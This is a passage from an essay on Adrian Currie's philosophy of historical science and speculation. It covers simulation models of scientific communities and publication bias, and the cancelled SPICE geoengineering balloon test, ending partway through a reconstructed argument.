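Simulations can also produce evidence. *In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny 2017) describes a computer model of a sauropod, a huge long-necked dinosaur. Its builders had to guess at the animal's muscles, and the model predicted how the animal walked. Fossil footprints matched the prediction. The footprints already existed, but the simulation gave researchers a new reason to examine them.

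Hypotheses about the past can also support one another. In the early nineteenth century, somebody found 78 medieval chessmen, most carved from walrus ivory, on the Scottish island of Lewis. In a popular history, Nancy Marie Brown argues that an Icelandic woman, Margret the Adroit, carved them. No direct evidence connects her to the chessmen, but an Icelandic saga mentions her as a carver, Iceland traded in walrus ivory from Greenland, and few people in that world could have done such fine work. Her bishop also spent money on beautiful things, and his tomb contained an ivory crozier that scholars associate with her. Currie and Sterelny consider the story far from certain, but they think very few stories would fit so many facts.

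### Story-telling and speculation

Currie and his fellow philosopher Kim Sterelny use Brown's story to defend narrative explanation. They define a narrative as a proposed explanation of one particular chain of events. Scientists sometimes dismiss such explanations as "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The palaeontologist Henry Gee has argued that fossils are so thinly scattered through time that any story connecting them merely reflects its teller's prejudices.

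Currie and Sterelny agree that people find stories seductive, but they think scientists can test them. They cite the archaeologist and philosopher Alison Wylie, who emphasises how often archaeological evidence upsets archaeologists' assumptions. In their view, a story is valuable if it directs people to such evidence. Brown's story, for example, gives researchers a reason to compare the chemistry of the chessmen's ivory with that of other carvings.

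They also argue that narratives can expose hidden assumptions in mathematical models. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis explained human cooperation with a separate model for each of its ingredients. In one model, people punish freeloaders only when enough others are ready to join in, so punishers have to signal their willingness and coordinate. But these abilities probably evolved only after people had become fairly cooperative, whereas the punishment was supposed to help start cooperation. Someone who tells the story in order will notice this problem, but it is easy to miss when studying one model at a time.

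Currie defends speculation in general in a similar way. Philosophers have usually called a hypothesis speculative because it lacks evidence. Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, objects that this gives little guidance about which speculations are good. He prefers a "function-first" account, which starts from what scientists use a speculation to do. In his earlier work, he values a speculative hypothesis for the new routes to knowledge it opens, however likely or unlikely it is to be true. He distinguishes three kinds:

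- **Productive speculation** leads to further research. The overkill hypothesis is productive because attempts to test it teach people about the extinctions, even if it is false.
- **Idle speculation** fits the evidence but leads nowhere. Currie and Sterelny give the example of an archaeologist's interpretations of Palaeolithic figurines, which they find quite plausible but can't see how anyone would test.
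- **Egregious speculation** makes things worse, because it strengthens an existing prejudice or misinforms the public.

Idle speculation is harder to tell from productive speculation in advance than in hindsight. If investigative scaffolding is as common as Currie thinks, nobody can predict what evidence a hypothesis will make relevant, so a funder can't reliably tell which kind a proposal is. The philosopher Hernan Bobadilla has suggested to Currie that truly idle speculation probably never occurs, and Currie thinks this may be right. If so, the distinction would exclude very little. A funder could still ask applicants what they would look for next if their hypothesis were true. Some productive ideas would fail this test, but it would probably filter out a good deal of guesswork.

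### Objections to Currie's optimism

In a 2019 symposium on the book, several philosophers questioned how far Currie's optimism was justified. Leonard Finkelman argued that this optimism depends on finding more fossils. For example, palaeontologists could reconstruct the forelimbs of *Tiktaalik*, an early relative of four-limbed animals, only because they found more remains. Currie replied that scientists can also find new traces in old specimens as their instruments and background knowledge improve.

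Joyce Havstad objects that many past events may have left no traces at all. Since nobody knows how many, she recommends agnosticism over optimism. Currie replies with the example of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If the bowl is perfectly smooth, the ball's final position reveals nothing about where it started, but if the bowl is dusty, the ball leaves a trail. Real systems are usually messy like the dusty bowl, so Currie doubts that they often destroy information completely. But information can survive in principle and still be impossible to recover in practice, for example if a thousand more balls have rolled through the dust. Currie's optimism therefore also depends on the ingenuity of future scientists.

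Currie accepts that the discussion revealed a tension in the book. He expects historical scientists to discover many interesting things, but his account implies that nobody can say which. He calls this "imprecise" optimism and is happy with it. It suits palaeontology, where almost any discovery is welcome. It offers less comfort to existential risk researchers, because they need answers to particular questions, such as whether a certain experiment could start a pandemic.

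In *Speculation in the Historical Sciences*, Turner largely accepts methodological omnivory and scaffolding but objects that Currie neglects the harm speculation can do. One of his examples is a museum exhibit of a tyrannosaur making a kill, which may give visitors false ideas about how much scientists know. Currie accepts the criticism, which led him to add the category of egregious speculation. He recommends that museums show which parts of a skeleton are guesswork, that journals consider publishing "exploratory" papers, and that research communities include people with different views.

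### From the deep past to the future

Currie wants existential risk researchers to borrow these methods. He grants that their situation is not exactly the same as a palaeontologist's, citing public neglect of rare catastrophes as one difference. Another difference is that new technological threats have left no traces, and he doesn't examine how this affects the methods.

Several of Currie's arguments about the historical sciences seem weaker when applied to unprecedented catastrophes. In the book, he reasons that if scientists do well when traces are poor, they should also do well when conditions are easier. But conditions are harder for someone who studies an unprecedented catastrophe, so this reasoning doesn't apply. His and Sterelny's answer to Gee also relies on physical remains that can contradict a favourite story, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened has left none.

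A story about the future is also harder to constrain. Brown knows that somebody made the chessmen and that they ended up on Lewis, so she only has to work out what happened in between. Someone who describes how a new technology might destroy civilisation knows only the starting point. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 33% chance.

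These problems are much smaller for some dangers than for others. Currie himself draws only the broad line between natural and technological risks, but the evidence available differs within each group:

| Danger | Evidence from the past | What the past leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Craters, layers of iridium, extinctions | How modern societies would respond |
| Huge eruption | Ash deposits, climate records, famines after smaller eruptions | The effect on worldwide trade in food |
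| Collapse of civilisation | Ruins and written records of regional collapses | A collapse with no unaffected neighbours |
| Nuclear war | Two bombed cities, weapons tests, false alarms | Hundreds of explosions within days |
| Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents | A germ designed to do harm |
| Advanced AI | The behaviour of existing systems | Systems more capable than any yet built |

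The comparison with historical science is strongest for asteroids and eruptions, because geologists who study them are practising historical science. Past societal collapses are useful but partial analogies. Archaeologists can find out how a society lost its cities or trade, and sometimes how it recovered, but no ancient society depended on electricity. For new technologies, researchers need a substitute for traces, the remains of past events that historical scientists use as evidence.

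Near misses are one possible source of evidence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty judged the report a false alarm. Such incidents are real events with records and witnesses, and they can surprise investigators as fossils do. But it is hard to judge how close an incident came to disaster, and analysts may disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented it.

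*Precursors* are smaller or earlier versions of the feared event. Mount Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, and harvests failed the following year in parts of Europe and North America. A historian can learn from this how a sudden cold summer affects food supplies, but not how a much longer cold period would affect billions of people. As in Currie's reasoning about the kiwi and the badger, a precursor is evidence only about the features it shares with the catastrophe.

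Researchers can also experiment on parts of a problem, an advantage that palaeontologists usually lack. For instance, engineers can test how well a transformer withstands the currents that a solar storm would cause. But an experiment on one part won't show how the whole system behaves.

*Models* can combine these pieces, but the sauropod simulation was convincing largely because its builders could check it against footprints. A model of a future catastrophe needs a similar check, which is impossible if it makes predictions only about the catastrophe itself. For example, researchers can test a model of how smoke from burning cities would cool the climate by applying it to smoke from large wildfires.

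Some of Currie's methods need no traces. Telling a story in order can reveal that a hospital's emergency plan depends on fuel deliveries, while the fuel company's plan depends on working telephones. Scaffolding can also work for the future. Researchers studying the collapse of civilisation would have no reason to count a country's spare transformers until somebody described how a solar storm might destroy the ones in use. By Currie's own standard, that description is productive speculation because it gives researchers something to count. Even a frightening description of a disaster would be idle if it suggested nothing that anyone could check beforehand.

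## What computer simulations of scientific communities show

Combining several weak kinds of evidence worked well in studying the marsupial lion, but scientists will go on doing such work only if they can publish it and find jobs. Nobody can rerun the history of a science under different rules to see who would have flourished, so philosophers use models. In *Modelling Scientific Communities*, O'Connor (2023) recommends them for groups and processes too complicated, and too spread out in time and space, to study by observation alone. Currie draws on two families of these models, and he later built a model with Avin.

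### Bandits and landscapes

A *bandit model* takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines and can learn the odds of each only by playing it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the idea to scientific communities. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%, but nobody knows the second figure. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far and tells some colleagues the results. There is a 35% chance that four or fewer of the first ten patients on the new treatment will recover. If every doctor hears of this result, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

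Zollman found that these communities settled on the better treatment more often, though more slowly, when each doctor heard from only a few colleagues. Some doctors then kept trying the new treatment for longer. Stubborn initial opinions had a similar effect. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the treatments differ very little. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman pointed out that each scientist would rather let others try the risky option and learn from their results, and that too few people try it if everyone reasons this way.

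The other family uses *epistemic landscapes*, which Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon adapted from evolutionary biology in 2009. Each point on a map represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists move around the map looking for peaks. "Followers" copy approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that a community does better with a mixture of both.

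The philosophers Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson soon found errors behind this result, and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma observed that the followers in the original model achieved so little that a community of mavericks would have done better without them. She built a different landscape model in which the two types helped each other, provided that scientists could move to fairly distant topics and knew something about work unlike their own. Because the value of variety depends on the details of the model, these models don't give Currie a general proof that wide search is better.

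### Which laboratories leave successors

Stanford and Currie explain scientific caution mainly by scientists' choices. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, considers a process that needs no choices. Successful laboratories train students who start their own laboratories and work in much the same way, so a style of research can spread through a community as a gene spreads through a population. The paper came out of a workshop that Currie and Huw Price organised at CSER.

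The simulation starts with a hundred laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risky. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risky laboratory earns between 2 and 20 units for a success, depending on the simulation, but succeeds less often. To set its success rate p, the program draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

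p = max(0, cx² − f)

O'Connor kept f at 0.02 and varied c from 0.1 to 0.4. When c is 0.2, nearly a third of the risky laboratories never succeed, and the best succeed 18% of the time. After each round of research, the program closes the oldest laboratory in a random sample. Then the laboratory with the most accumulated credit in another sample founds a new one of the same type. O'Connor ran a thousand simulations of a thousand rounds for each combination of settings.

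Risky laboratories could take over even when they earned less on average than conservative ones. With c at 0.2 and ten units for a risky success, they initially earned an average of about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for conservative laboratories, yet each type took over equally often. This happened because the earnings of risky laboratories vary so much. At these settings, about 29% of them can expect to earn more than a conservative laboratory, and the best can expect 1.8 units a round. Since the most successful laboratories start the new ones, a few great successes can make up for many failures.

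Fiercer competition helped risky science for the same reason. When the program samples one laboratory at a time, chance alone decides which ones reproduce, but when it samples all hundred, only the most successful laboratory ever does, and that one is usually risky. This counts against Stanford's suggestion that competition for jobs makes science more cautious. O'Connor warns against treating the result as definitive, because the model leaves out the fact that young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job. Competition could make individual scientists choose safer projects while also favouring the few who take risks and succeed.

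The result changed when success was hard to pass on. An economist who builds models of household bargaining can teach a student to build more of them, but Einstein couldn't teach a student to repeat his successes. To represent this difference, O'Connor varied the probability that a new risky laboratory would inherit its parent's success rate instead of drawing a fresh one. When this probability was low, conservative laboratories usually took over, because a brilliant risk-taker's students got their own laboratories but on average did no better than other risk-takers. Increasing the rewards for risky research may therefore not make it spread very far.

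How much this matters to Currie depends on which kind of wide search he wants. Supervisors can teach students to combine evidence from several disciplines, so that style of research could spread. Betting on unlikely answers looks more like the risky research in the model, because one lucky bet doesn't prepare a student to make another.

The model also assumes that success brings credit. O'Connor says it applies best where credit and scientific progress go together. They may not go together in existential risk research, where it is hard to tell whether a warning was right.

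### Whether rewards can change the mix

It was unclear why anyone in Thoma's model would choose to explore. Thoma suggested that money and prestige could attract enough people. In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen concludes that using credit to produce a good mixture of bold and cautious scientists is harder than it seems.

In Heesen's model, a scientist chooses how much impact to aim for (c) and how likely the project should be to succeed (p). These choices determine how fast she can work, written λ(p, c). A project with more impact takes longer or is more likely to fail. Her expected credit per unit of time is

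C = c × p × λ(p, c)

Heesen assumes that no project is certain to succeed, and that each further gain in impact, safety or speed is harder to achieve than the last. These assumptions imply that each scientist has exactly one best combination of the three. In his example, one scientist does best by aiming for an impact of 0.38 with a 52% chance of success, and another by aiming for 0.52 with a 38% chance. The two differ in what they believe they can do well, though they may want credit equally and have the same attitude to risk.

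The mix of bold and cautious scientists in a community of credit-seekers therefore depends on its members' abilities, and Heesen sees no reason to expect that mix to be the best one for science. A funder could offer extra rewards for high-impact work. If credit rose with the square of impact, the two scientists would aim for 0.53 and 0.64. Both would become bolder, but the proportions of the two types would stay the same. If a field had 30% bold scientists and 70% cautious ones but needed 60% and 40%, this reform couldn't produce the right mix.

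The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that, under certain assumptions, scientists are best distributed across research problems when they receive credit in proportion to impact. A funder who departs from this rule to encourage boldness may therefore end up with too many people on some problems and too few on others.

Heesen assumes that a scientist's abilities change little during her career, and cites studies in which productivity stays constant on average and high-impact papers appear at random points in a career. But a field can also change its mix of scientists by recruiting different people, as happens in O'Connor's simulation, where no laboratory changes how it does research. Heesen also leaves open whether professional training helps to form these abilities. His result is a problem for reforms that offer existing scientists larger rewards for long shots, but a much smaller problem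 for a centre that hires people with unusual backgrounds.

O'Connor and Heesen chose most of their numbers for convenience. In *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, Harnagel (2018) instead used publication data and studies of peer review to calibrate a landscape model of research funding. In that model, funding lotteries performed about as well as a funder who selected projects perfectly. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin found that schemes with some random allocation did much better than peer review on large landscapes. Calibration makes a model more useful to policymakers, but it needs data, and existential risk research is a small, young field that has had few funding rounds to learn from.

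### Sharp evidence and independent evidence

Currie and Avin's model, built at CSER, concerns methods of gathering evidence. *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method Bias* (Currie and Avin 2019) starts from the view that no single scientific method suits every problem. If so, scientists can use the wrong one, which Currie and Avin call *method mismatch*. One likely cause is *method bias*, a community's preference for one kind of method or evidence, whether or not it suits the problem. Journals can show this bias in the papers they accept. Currie and Avin don't think the bias is always harmful, and some preference of this kind is often unavoidable.

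They distinguish two properties of evidence. *Sharpness* is how strongly a piece of evidence should change belief in a hypothesis. In one of their examples, a single result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 95%. Such a result would have to be about 1,900 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. Scientists who run controlled experiments often aim for evidence like this, because each control rules out another explanation.

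*Independence* is how little background theory two lines of evidence share. For example, climate scientists can estimate past temperatures from boreholes, because the temperature at each depth reflects past surface temperatures. They can also use pollen in sediments, because plants produce different amounts in warm and cold periods. The borehole method relies on assumptions about heat from inside the Earth, and the pollen method relies on assumptions about plants. If the two estimates agree, a single faulty assumption is unlikely to be the reason. The three studies of the marsupial lion were less independent because they shared some assumptions.

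Currie and Avin suggest that several scientific disputes are partly about which property matters more. Supporters of evidence-based medicine want sharp evidence from randomised trials. Their critics would also consider case histories and laboratory studies of how a drug works. In ecology, some researchers explain the numbers of each species by competition and predation, and support this with many kinds of indirect evidence. Others demand a sharper test showing that a model without these interactions couldn't produce the same pattern. Currie and Avin acknowledge that they need more argument to show that their distinction captures these disputes.

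### How the simulation works

In the simulation, each location on a landscape represents a method of producing evidence, and its height represents how sharp that evidence is. The distance between two methods represents how independent they are, so methods that are far apart share little background theory. For three or more methods, the program measures independence by the area of the polygon that encloses them.

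Each location also has a potential height, which limits how sharp its evidence can normally become, and at the start the actual height is only a fraction of this. Simulated scientists begin at random locations and know only the methods within five squares of them. On each turn, which stands for about three months of research, a scientist does one of four things:

- *Explore.* She jumps to a random location that she hasn't explored and learns about the methods around it. This could represent fieldwork or reading in a new subject.
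- *Generate.* She spends six turns, or a year and a half, on developing a technique. This raises the sharpness of her current location, and of one other chosen at random, to its potential. She then collects evidence immediately, before anyone else can.
- *Exploit.* She collects evidence with any method she knows. This slightly reduces the sharpness available there, because repeating the same study teaches people less.
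- *Submit.* If her evidence meets the standard for publication, she publishes all of it and starts a new collection.

Two types of scientist compete. Obligates look for sharpness and always exploit the highest peak they can see. Omnivores look for independence and exploit the usable method farthest from the evidence they already have. Unlike real omnivores, who use whatever fits the case, these follow one fixed rule. The two types also have different probabilities of choosing each action:

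| | Explore | Generate | Exploit | Submit | Standard for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligate | 1/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 | Total sharpness above three times the landscape's ceiling |
| Omnivore | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Evidence that spans at least a fifth of the landscape |

For example, suppose the landscape is 100 squares by 100 and its ceiling is 10. An obligate needs a total sharpness above 30, so she normally needs at least four pieces of evidence, even on the highest peak. An omnivore could publish with three if they formed a triangle with a base of 80 squares and a height of 50, which would cover 2,000 squares, exactly a fifth of the landscape. The omnivore's evidence could be extremely dull, because the rule only requires its sharpness to be above zero.

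After a set number of turns, the program counts the papers published by each type, and some scientists switch to the type that has published more. Currie and Avin use this to find out which type a given set of conditions favours, not to describe the history of a real science. They adjusted the settings in advance until the two types survived in roughly equal numbers, which gave them a neutral case for comparison. Because they chose the settings to produce this even split, it isn't evidence of how many omnivores a real community should have.

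### Changing the landscape and the journals

Currie and Avin first varied the total amount of sharpness on the landscape, with fifty runs for each value. By the end of 150 turns, omnivores dominated poor landscapes and obligates did better on rich ones. Currie and Avin then kept the total about the same and varied how closely the peaks clustered, again with fifty runs for each value. Obligates did better when the peaks were crowded in the centre, and omnivores when the peaks were scattered.

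These results fit Currie's view that omnivores suit sciences with scarce, scattered evidence. But they follow quite directly from the publication rules, under which an omnivore needs evidence from places far apart and an obligate needs high peaks. So Currie and Avin treat them as a check that the model behaves as it should. Showing that palaeontologists really do better as omnivores requires evidence from palaeontology.

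Currie and Avin next took a landscape that strongly favoured obligates, with abundant sharpness and clustered peaks, and made the publication standard easier for omnivores to meet. Under the ordinary standard, almost no omnivores remained at the end. Easier standards kept some in the community, but they made up less than a quarter of it even under the strongest bias in their favour. The community's published evidence became more independent as the number of omnivores rose.

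Currie and Avin then changed only the obligates' standard, which had no systematic effect on the independence of the published evidence. A hypothetical example suggests why. If obligates publish a hundred papers and omnivores publish two, making publication twice as hard for obligates still leaves them ahead by fifty to two. An easier standard for omnivores might raise their two papers to twenty. Currie and Avin tentatively conclude that helping the type at a disadvantage works better than hindering the other.

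A stricter standard for omnivores had a different effect on the same landscape. Even after nearly all of them had gone, raising the standard further increased the total sharpness of the published evidence slightly, though results varied a good deal between runs. Currie and Avin think the stricter standard removed a few omnivores who had survived by luck. Method bias can therefore make a community either more varied or more focused.

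An editor might call a journal's policy unbiased because it lets each type do as well as the evidence allows, or because it keeps the two types in balance. On a landscape that suits obligates, the first policy eliminates nearly all the omnivores, while the second requires actively helping them. Currie and Avin don't say which is better, because that depends on what people want from the science.

### What more independence costs

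Currie and Avin compared three landscapes under three publishing policies to see what is lost by helping one type. Each cell in this table gives total sharpness and then total independence. Both totals equal 1 on the neutral landscape with no bias.

| Landscape | No bias | Bias towards omnivores | Bias towards obligates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1, 1 | 0.68, 1.38 | 1.72, 0.47 |
| Suits omnivores | 0.31, 1.69 | 0.31, 2.04 | 0.46, 1.54 |
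| Suits obligates | 11.37, 0.17 | 9.08, 0.38 | 11.93, 0.16 |

On the landscape that suits obligates, favouring omnivores lowers sharpness by 20%, from 11.37 to 9.08, but raises independence by 124%, from 0.17 to 0.38. On the landscape that suits omnivores, favouring obligates lowers independence by 9% but raises sharpness by 48%. Currie and Avin infer that the gain exceeds the loss in both cases. They suggest that a community may benefit greatly from having at least a few researchers who use the less suitable strategy.

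The inference depends on comparing percentages. In the table's units, the community loses 2.29 of sharpness under the first policy and gains only 0.21 of independence. Under the second, it loses 0.15 of independence and gains the same amount of sharpness. The percentage gains look large because the community started with so little of the property it gained, so they alone don't show that the gain was worth the loss.

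The table's units aren't a fair common measure either, because nobody has shown that a unit of sharpness is worth as much as a unit of independence. One unit of sharpness is the amount that scientists extracted from the neutral landscape. On the landscape that suits obligates, favouring omnivores would be worthwhile only if a unit of independence were worth more than about eleven units of sharpness. That is possible, because a community with plenty of experiments of one kind might learn more from a single independent check than from another experiment. Currie and Avin acknowledge that they have no non-arbitrary way to combine the two properties. They call the different sizes of the gains and losses suggestive, and say that empirical confirmation could support an argument for using several methods.

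The table also bears on Currie's worry about existential risk research, though Currie and Avin don't discuss it in those terms. A field with dull, scattered evidence presumably resembles the landscape that suits omnivores. On that landscape, a bias towards obligates did little damage, reducing independence by only 9%. But Currie complains that journals and departments hinder work across disciplines, and the table seems to cover only policies that make publication easier for one type. A rule that shut omnivores out of the journals altogether could do much more harm.

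### From the model to a real field

Currie and Avin describe their model as a formalised thought experiment. They based it on assumptions they find reasonable, not on data about real scientists, and they say it makes no predictions as it stands. It can show how a publishing rule might keep a struggling method alive, and building it requires them to say exactly what they mean by a rule. An editor couldn't use it to decide how far to lower a standard, because the answer would depend on numbers nobody has measured.

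The simulation suggests a testable hypothesis. Lowering the requirements for a disadvantaged method should increase the variety of published evidence more than raising the requirements for the dominant method. A group of experimental journals could test this. Some would accept papers that combine several weaker kinds of evidence, others would demand stronger experiments than before, and the rest would change nothing. After a few years, researchers could compare the range of methods in each group's papers. Currie and Avin expect many practical difficulties, one of which would be deciding how to measure independence outside a simulation.

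Some of the model's simplifications probably matter. It records how sharp each piece of evidence is and where it came from, but not whether the pieces agree. An omnivore whose three independent methods gave three different answers would still get a publication. Nobody in the simulation reaches a false conclusion, so it can't show whether omnivores or obligates make fewer mistakes. The main argument for independent evidence is that it protects scientists from error, and the model assumes this benefit.

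The model also covers only part of what Currie calls creativity. An omnivore resembles a hot searcher because she is twice as likely to leap to an unfamiliar place as to choose any one of the other three actions, but she leaps only between methods of testing hypotheses that everyone has already agreed to consider. At best, then, the simulation supports making room for the volcanologist, the economist and the historian who study one question with different evidence, but not for the physicist with twenty strange ideas about how the world might end.

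Currie and Avin think that a community's standards belong to the study of how scientists justify their claims. Philosophers have often treated the relation between evidence and hypothesis as a matter of logic or probability, separate from how scientists organise their work. Currie and Avin argue that this is too narrow, because probability theory can explain why independent evidence is powerful but not why one group of scientists should look for it while another should look for sharp evidence. A more traditional philosopher could answer that standards affect only which evidence scientists produce, not how strongly it supports a hypothesis. The simulation doesn't settle this dispute, because it models only the production of evidence.

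They think method bias is most dangerous when governments act on the results. They name the effects of climate change, the effectiveness of medical treatments and the safety of new AI technologies as subjects where people should ask whether they are demanding the right kind of evidence. Decisive evidence from a controlled experiment may be a poor guide to what happens outside the laboratory, where many more factors affect the outcome. Safety tests of AI models have this weakness, so developers and regulators may also need other kinds of evidence, even if each kind is less decisive.

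The simulation assumes that a community broadly agrees about which hypotheses matter and accepts a method's results as evidence once somebody has discovered the method. Currie and Avin compare this to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers share a framework and work on problems within it. Asteroid researchers probably come close, since they agree that craters are evidence of past impacts. Existential risk researchers as a whole may disagree about whether a near miss, an expert's estimate or a detailed scenario is evidence at all, and there may be dangers that nobody has hypothesised. An editor who wanted to help omnivores in this field would first have to decide which of these things count as evidence.

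## Matching incentives to the problem, and the case of geoengineering

In Currie and Avin's simulation, the same publishing rule had different effects on different landscapes, so judging a rule required knowing what kind of problem the scientists faced. This idea underlies Currie's term *well-adapted*, which describes a science whose incentives promote the results people want from it, given its epistemic situation. A community can therefore become badly adapted without changing its rules. For example, a promotion rule that suited a university's chemists in 1960 may suit them badly now, because they have solved the easier problems or because the public wants something else from them.

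### Adapted scientists

Scientists can adapt very well to their incentives even when their science is badly adapted to its problem. A volcanologist who avoids economists, publishes in her subject's leading journal and gets a permanent job has responded sensibly to her incentives. But if every volcanologist does the same, nobody finds out what a huge eruption would do to the food trade. Currie thinks scientists will adapt to whatever incentives exist "well enough without our help", so he asks whether the incentives themselves are right.

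Currie complains that formal models often blur the distinction between how scientists do under given conditions and how a funder should set the rewards. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model and Zollman's bandit model, for instance, address the first question and not the second, although Currie grants that the second is probably implicit in much of this work. Heesen's model comes closer to the second because it considers a change in the rewards.

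### Kitcher's well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher instead starts by asking what research a society should pursue. On Currie's account, Kitcher calls a science *well-ordered* to the extent that people choose its research through something close to an ideal deliberation. The deliberators weigh what people would want from research if they were well informed (their "tutored" preferences), how efficiently each research programme would meet those preferences, the money and other resources it would need, and its ethical drawbacks.

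Currie disagrees about efficiency and cost. He argues that neither is fixed for a research programme, because both depend partly on the social arrangements under which scientists work, some of which people can change.

Changing researchers' incentives can change which project is most worth funding. Suppose a panel can fund one of two equally expensive projects, one to improve forecasts of solar storms and the other to find out how a storm would affect food supplies. The panel values success in the food project at 2 units and success in the forecasting project at 1, but it gives the food project only a 20% chance of success, compared with 60% for forecasting. The expected values are therefore 0.4 and 0.6, so the panel funds the forecasts. Now suppose the food project usually fails because its researchers leave for safer posts in their own disciplines, and a better promotion rule would raise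 its chance to 40%. Its expected value would then be 0.8, and it would be the better choice. The panel deliberated carefully, but it overlooked that the 20% was partly a result of how universities promote researchers.

A defender of Kitcher could accept all of this and reply that the panel should have considered a third option, the food project with a new promotion rule, along with what changing the rule would require. Nothing in Currie's summary of Kitcher rules this out. Currie's idea seems to fill in part of Kitcher's ideal rather than compete with it.

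It is still a useful addition, because choosing the wrong research and rewarding it badly are different mistakes, often made by different people. A research council can choose the food project, but it can't promote anyone. Incentives are also harder to tailor to each project, since a university's promotion rule applies to many subjects at once. A rule that helped research on solar storms might harm chemistry, and Currie's definition gives no way to weigh one field's adaptation against another's.

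The definition also doesn't specify whose desires count. A laboratory that effectively rewarded its staff for developing nerve gas would be well-adapted if nerve gas was the desired result. Currie wants incentives to serve the values that Kitcher and others discuss, so he seems to need an account like Kitcher's to supply the goals. This omission causes little trouble for existential risk in general, because few people want humanity to die out, but it is a much bigger problem for research into technologies that some people hope will prevent a catastrophe and others fear will cause one.

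### The balloon that never flew

Geoengineering is one such technology. The term covers deliberate, large-scale interventions in the climate, either to reflect more sunlight into space or to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Currie examines a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering).

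The idea behind SPICE was to copy volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines put so much sulphuric acid into the atmosphere that average temperatures fell by roughly half a degree for a few years. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project*, the £1.6 million project investigated whether a balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre pipe to deliver similar particles. The team planned to test a smaller balloon at a height of one kilometre and use the results in computer models of how the full-sized version would behave in high winds. The test would have released only water, about 150 litres according to Scientific American's *Canceled*. Matthew Watson, the University of Bristol volcanologist who led the project, compared this to two bathtubs' worth over a field.

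The team announced the test in mid-September 2011, and the project's advisers had it postponed before the end of the month, as Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) reports. The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), used a *stage-gate*, a point at which a project must satisfy certain conditions before it can continue. Fondazione Bassetti lists five conditions:

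1. The team has identified the risks and can manage them, and they are acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has explained clearly what the project is and what it is for.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to review them.
5. The team has ways to find out what the public and other interested groups think.

An independent panel judged the team's answers. The last three conditions go well beyond physical safety, and the panel wanted more discussion with the public. Meanwhile, more than fifty campaigning organisations signed a letter demanding an end to the project. According to Nature's *SPICE put on ice* (2011), the campaign group ETC credited the letter with stopping the test, whereas Watson said the postponement resulted from the independent consultation.

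In May 2012 the team called the test off. Watson gave several reasons, including the lack of rules for such experiments. Somebody involved had also applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and most of the team learned about it only a year into the work. Watson said this caused many of them "significant discomfort". In a blog post copied in The Mail Archive (2012), Watson also explained that the test was meant to inform the computer models, so it became less useful as the project went on, and any further delay would amount to cancellation.

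This last reason fits Currie's argument particularly well, although he doesn't discuss it. A grant runs for a fixed time, so a funder can end an experiment by asking for another round of consultation, even if nobody decides the experiment is wrong.

### Why scientists might stay away

Currie thinks the cancellation may have affected many scientists who had nothing to do with SPICE. They have to guess which subjects will give them publications, grants and jobs. When a well-funded, respected team can't spray some water over a field, others may conclude that the whole subject is a "bad bet".

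Geoengineering was already unattractive to scientists in three ways. Much of the research is speculative, so they should expect failures. The basic theory is simple, but the climate is so large and complicated that laboratory work can't show what an intervention would do, and outdoor tests are expensive and attract publicity. The work also needs chemists, engineers and climate modellers to cooperate, which can harm their careers in their own disciplines.

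Rules add to these burdens, because consultation takes time and a requirement to be open about unfinished work may reduce the credit a scientist gets for a discovery. Engineers and scientists also treat patents differently, which made SPICE's difficulties worse. Even if research continues, Currie expects a different and less varied group to do it, perhaps those who care least about public disapproval.

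*Reviewer 2 does geoengineering* (carbondioxide-removal.eu, 2020) reports that Watson received a death threat during SPICE. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist, told O'Callaghan in *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026) that the subject had been "pretty taboo for a long time". These accounts sound like evidence of a reputation trap, but neither shows how many scientists avoided the field, or whether SPICE was the reason.

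Currie's evidence for a wider effect is that nobody had carried out a field experiment in aerosol spraying for more than six years, and he says only that SPICE's failure "could take some of the blame". This single case shows that his mechanism is plausible and how it might work in detail, but not how strong the effect was, because nobody knows what would have happened if the balloon had flown. Someone could compare the number of scientists entering solar geoengineering before and after 2012 with the number entering carbon removal, which had no similar public failure. Even this comparison would be difficult, because a count based on the word "geoengineering" would fall if scientists merely renamed their work.

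Watson's complaint that there were too few rules also weakens the case for blaming governance. Scientists can plan for conditions they know in advance, but without rules they can't tell who might stop them or when. Good rules might therefore make a controversial subject a safer career choice. Currie mentions the lack of rules at SPICE but mostly discusses how governance deters scientists.

### Should anyone do this research?

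Currie describes two tensions. The first is between the reasons for and against doing the research at all. Geoengineering might limit the damage from climate change while countries cut their emissions, and a government that deployed it without good research could do terrible harm. But the research may itself be dangerous. Currie reconstructs an argument by Ricardo Navarro, an engineer and environmental activist, as follows:

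1. Research would make it possible to deploy geoengineering.
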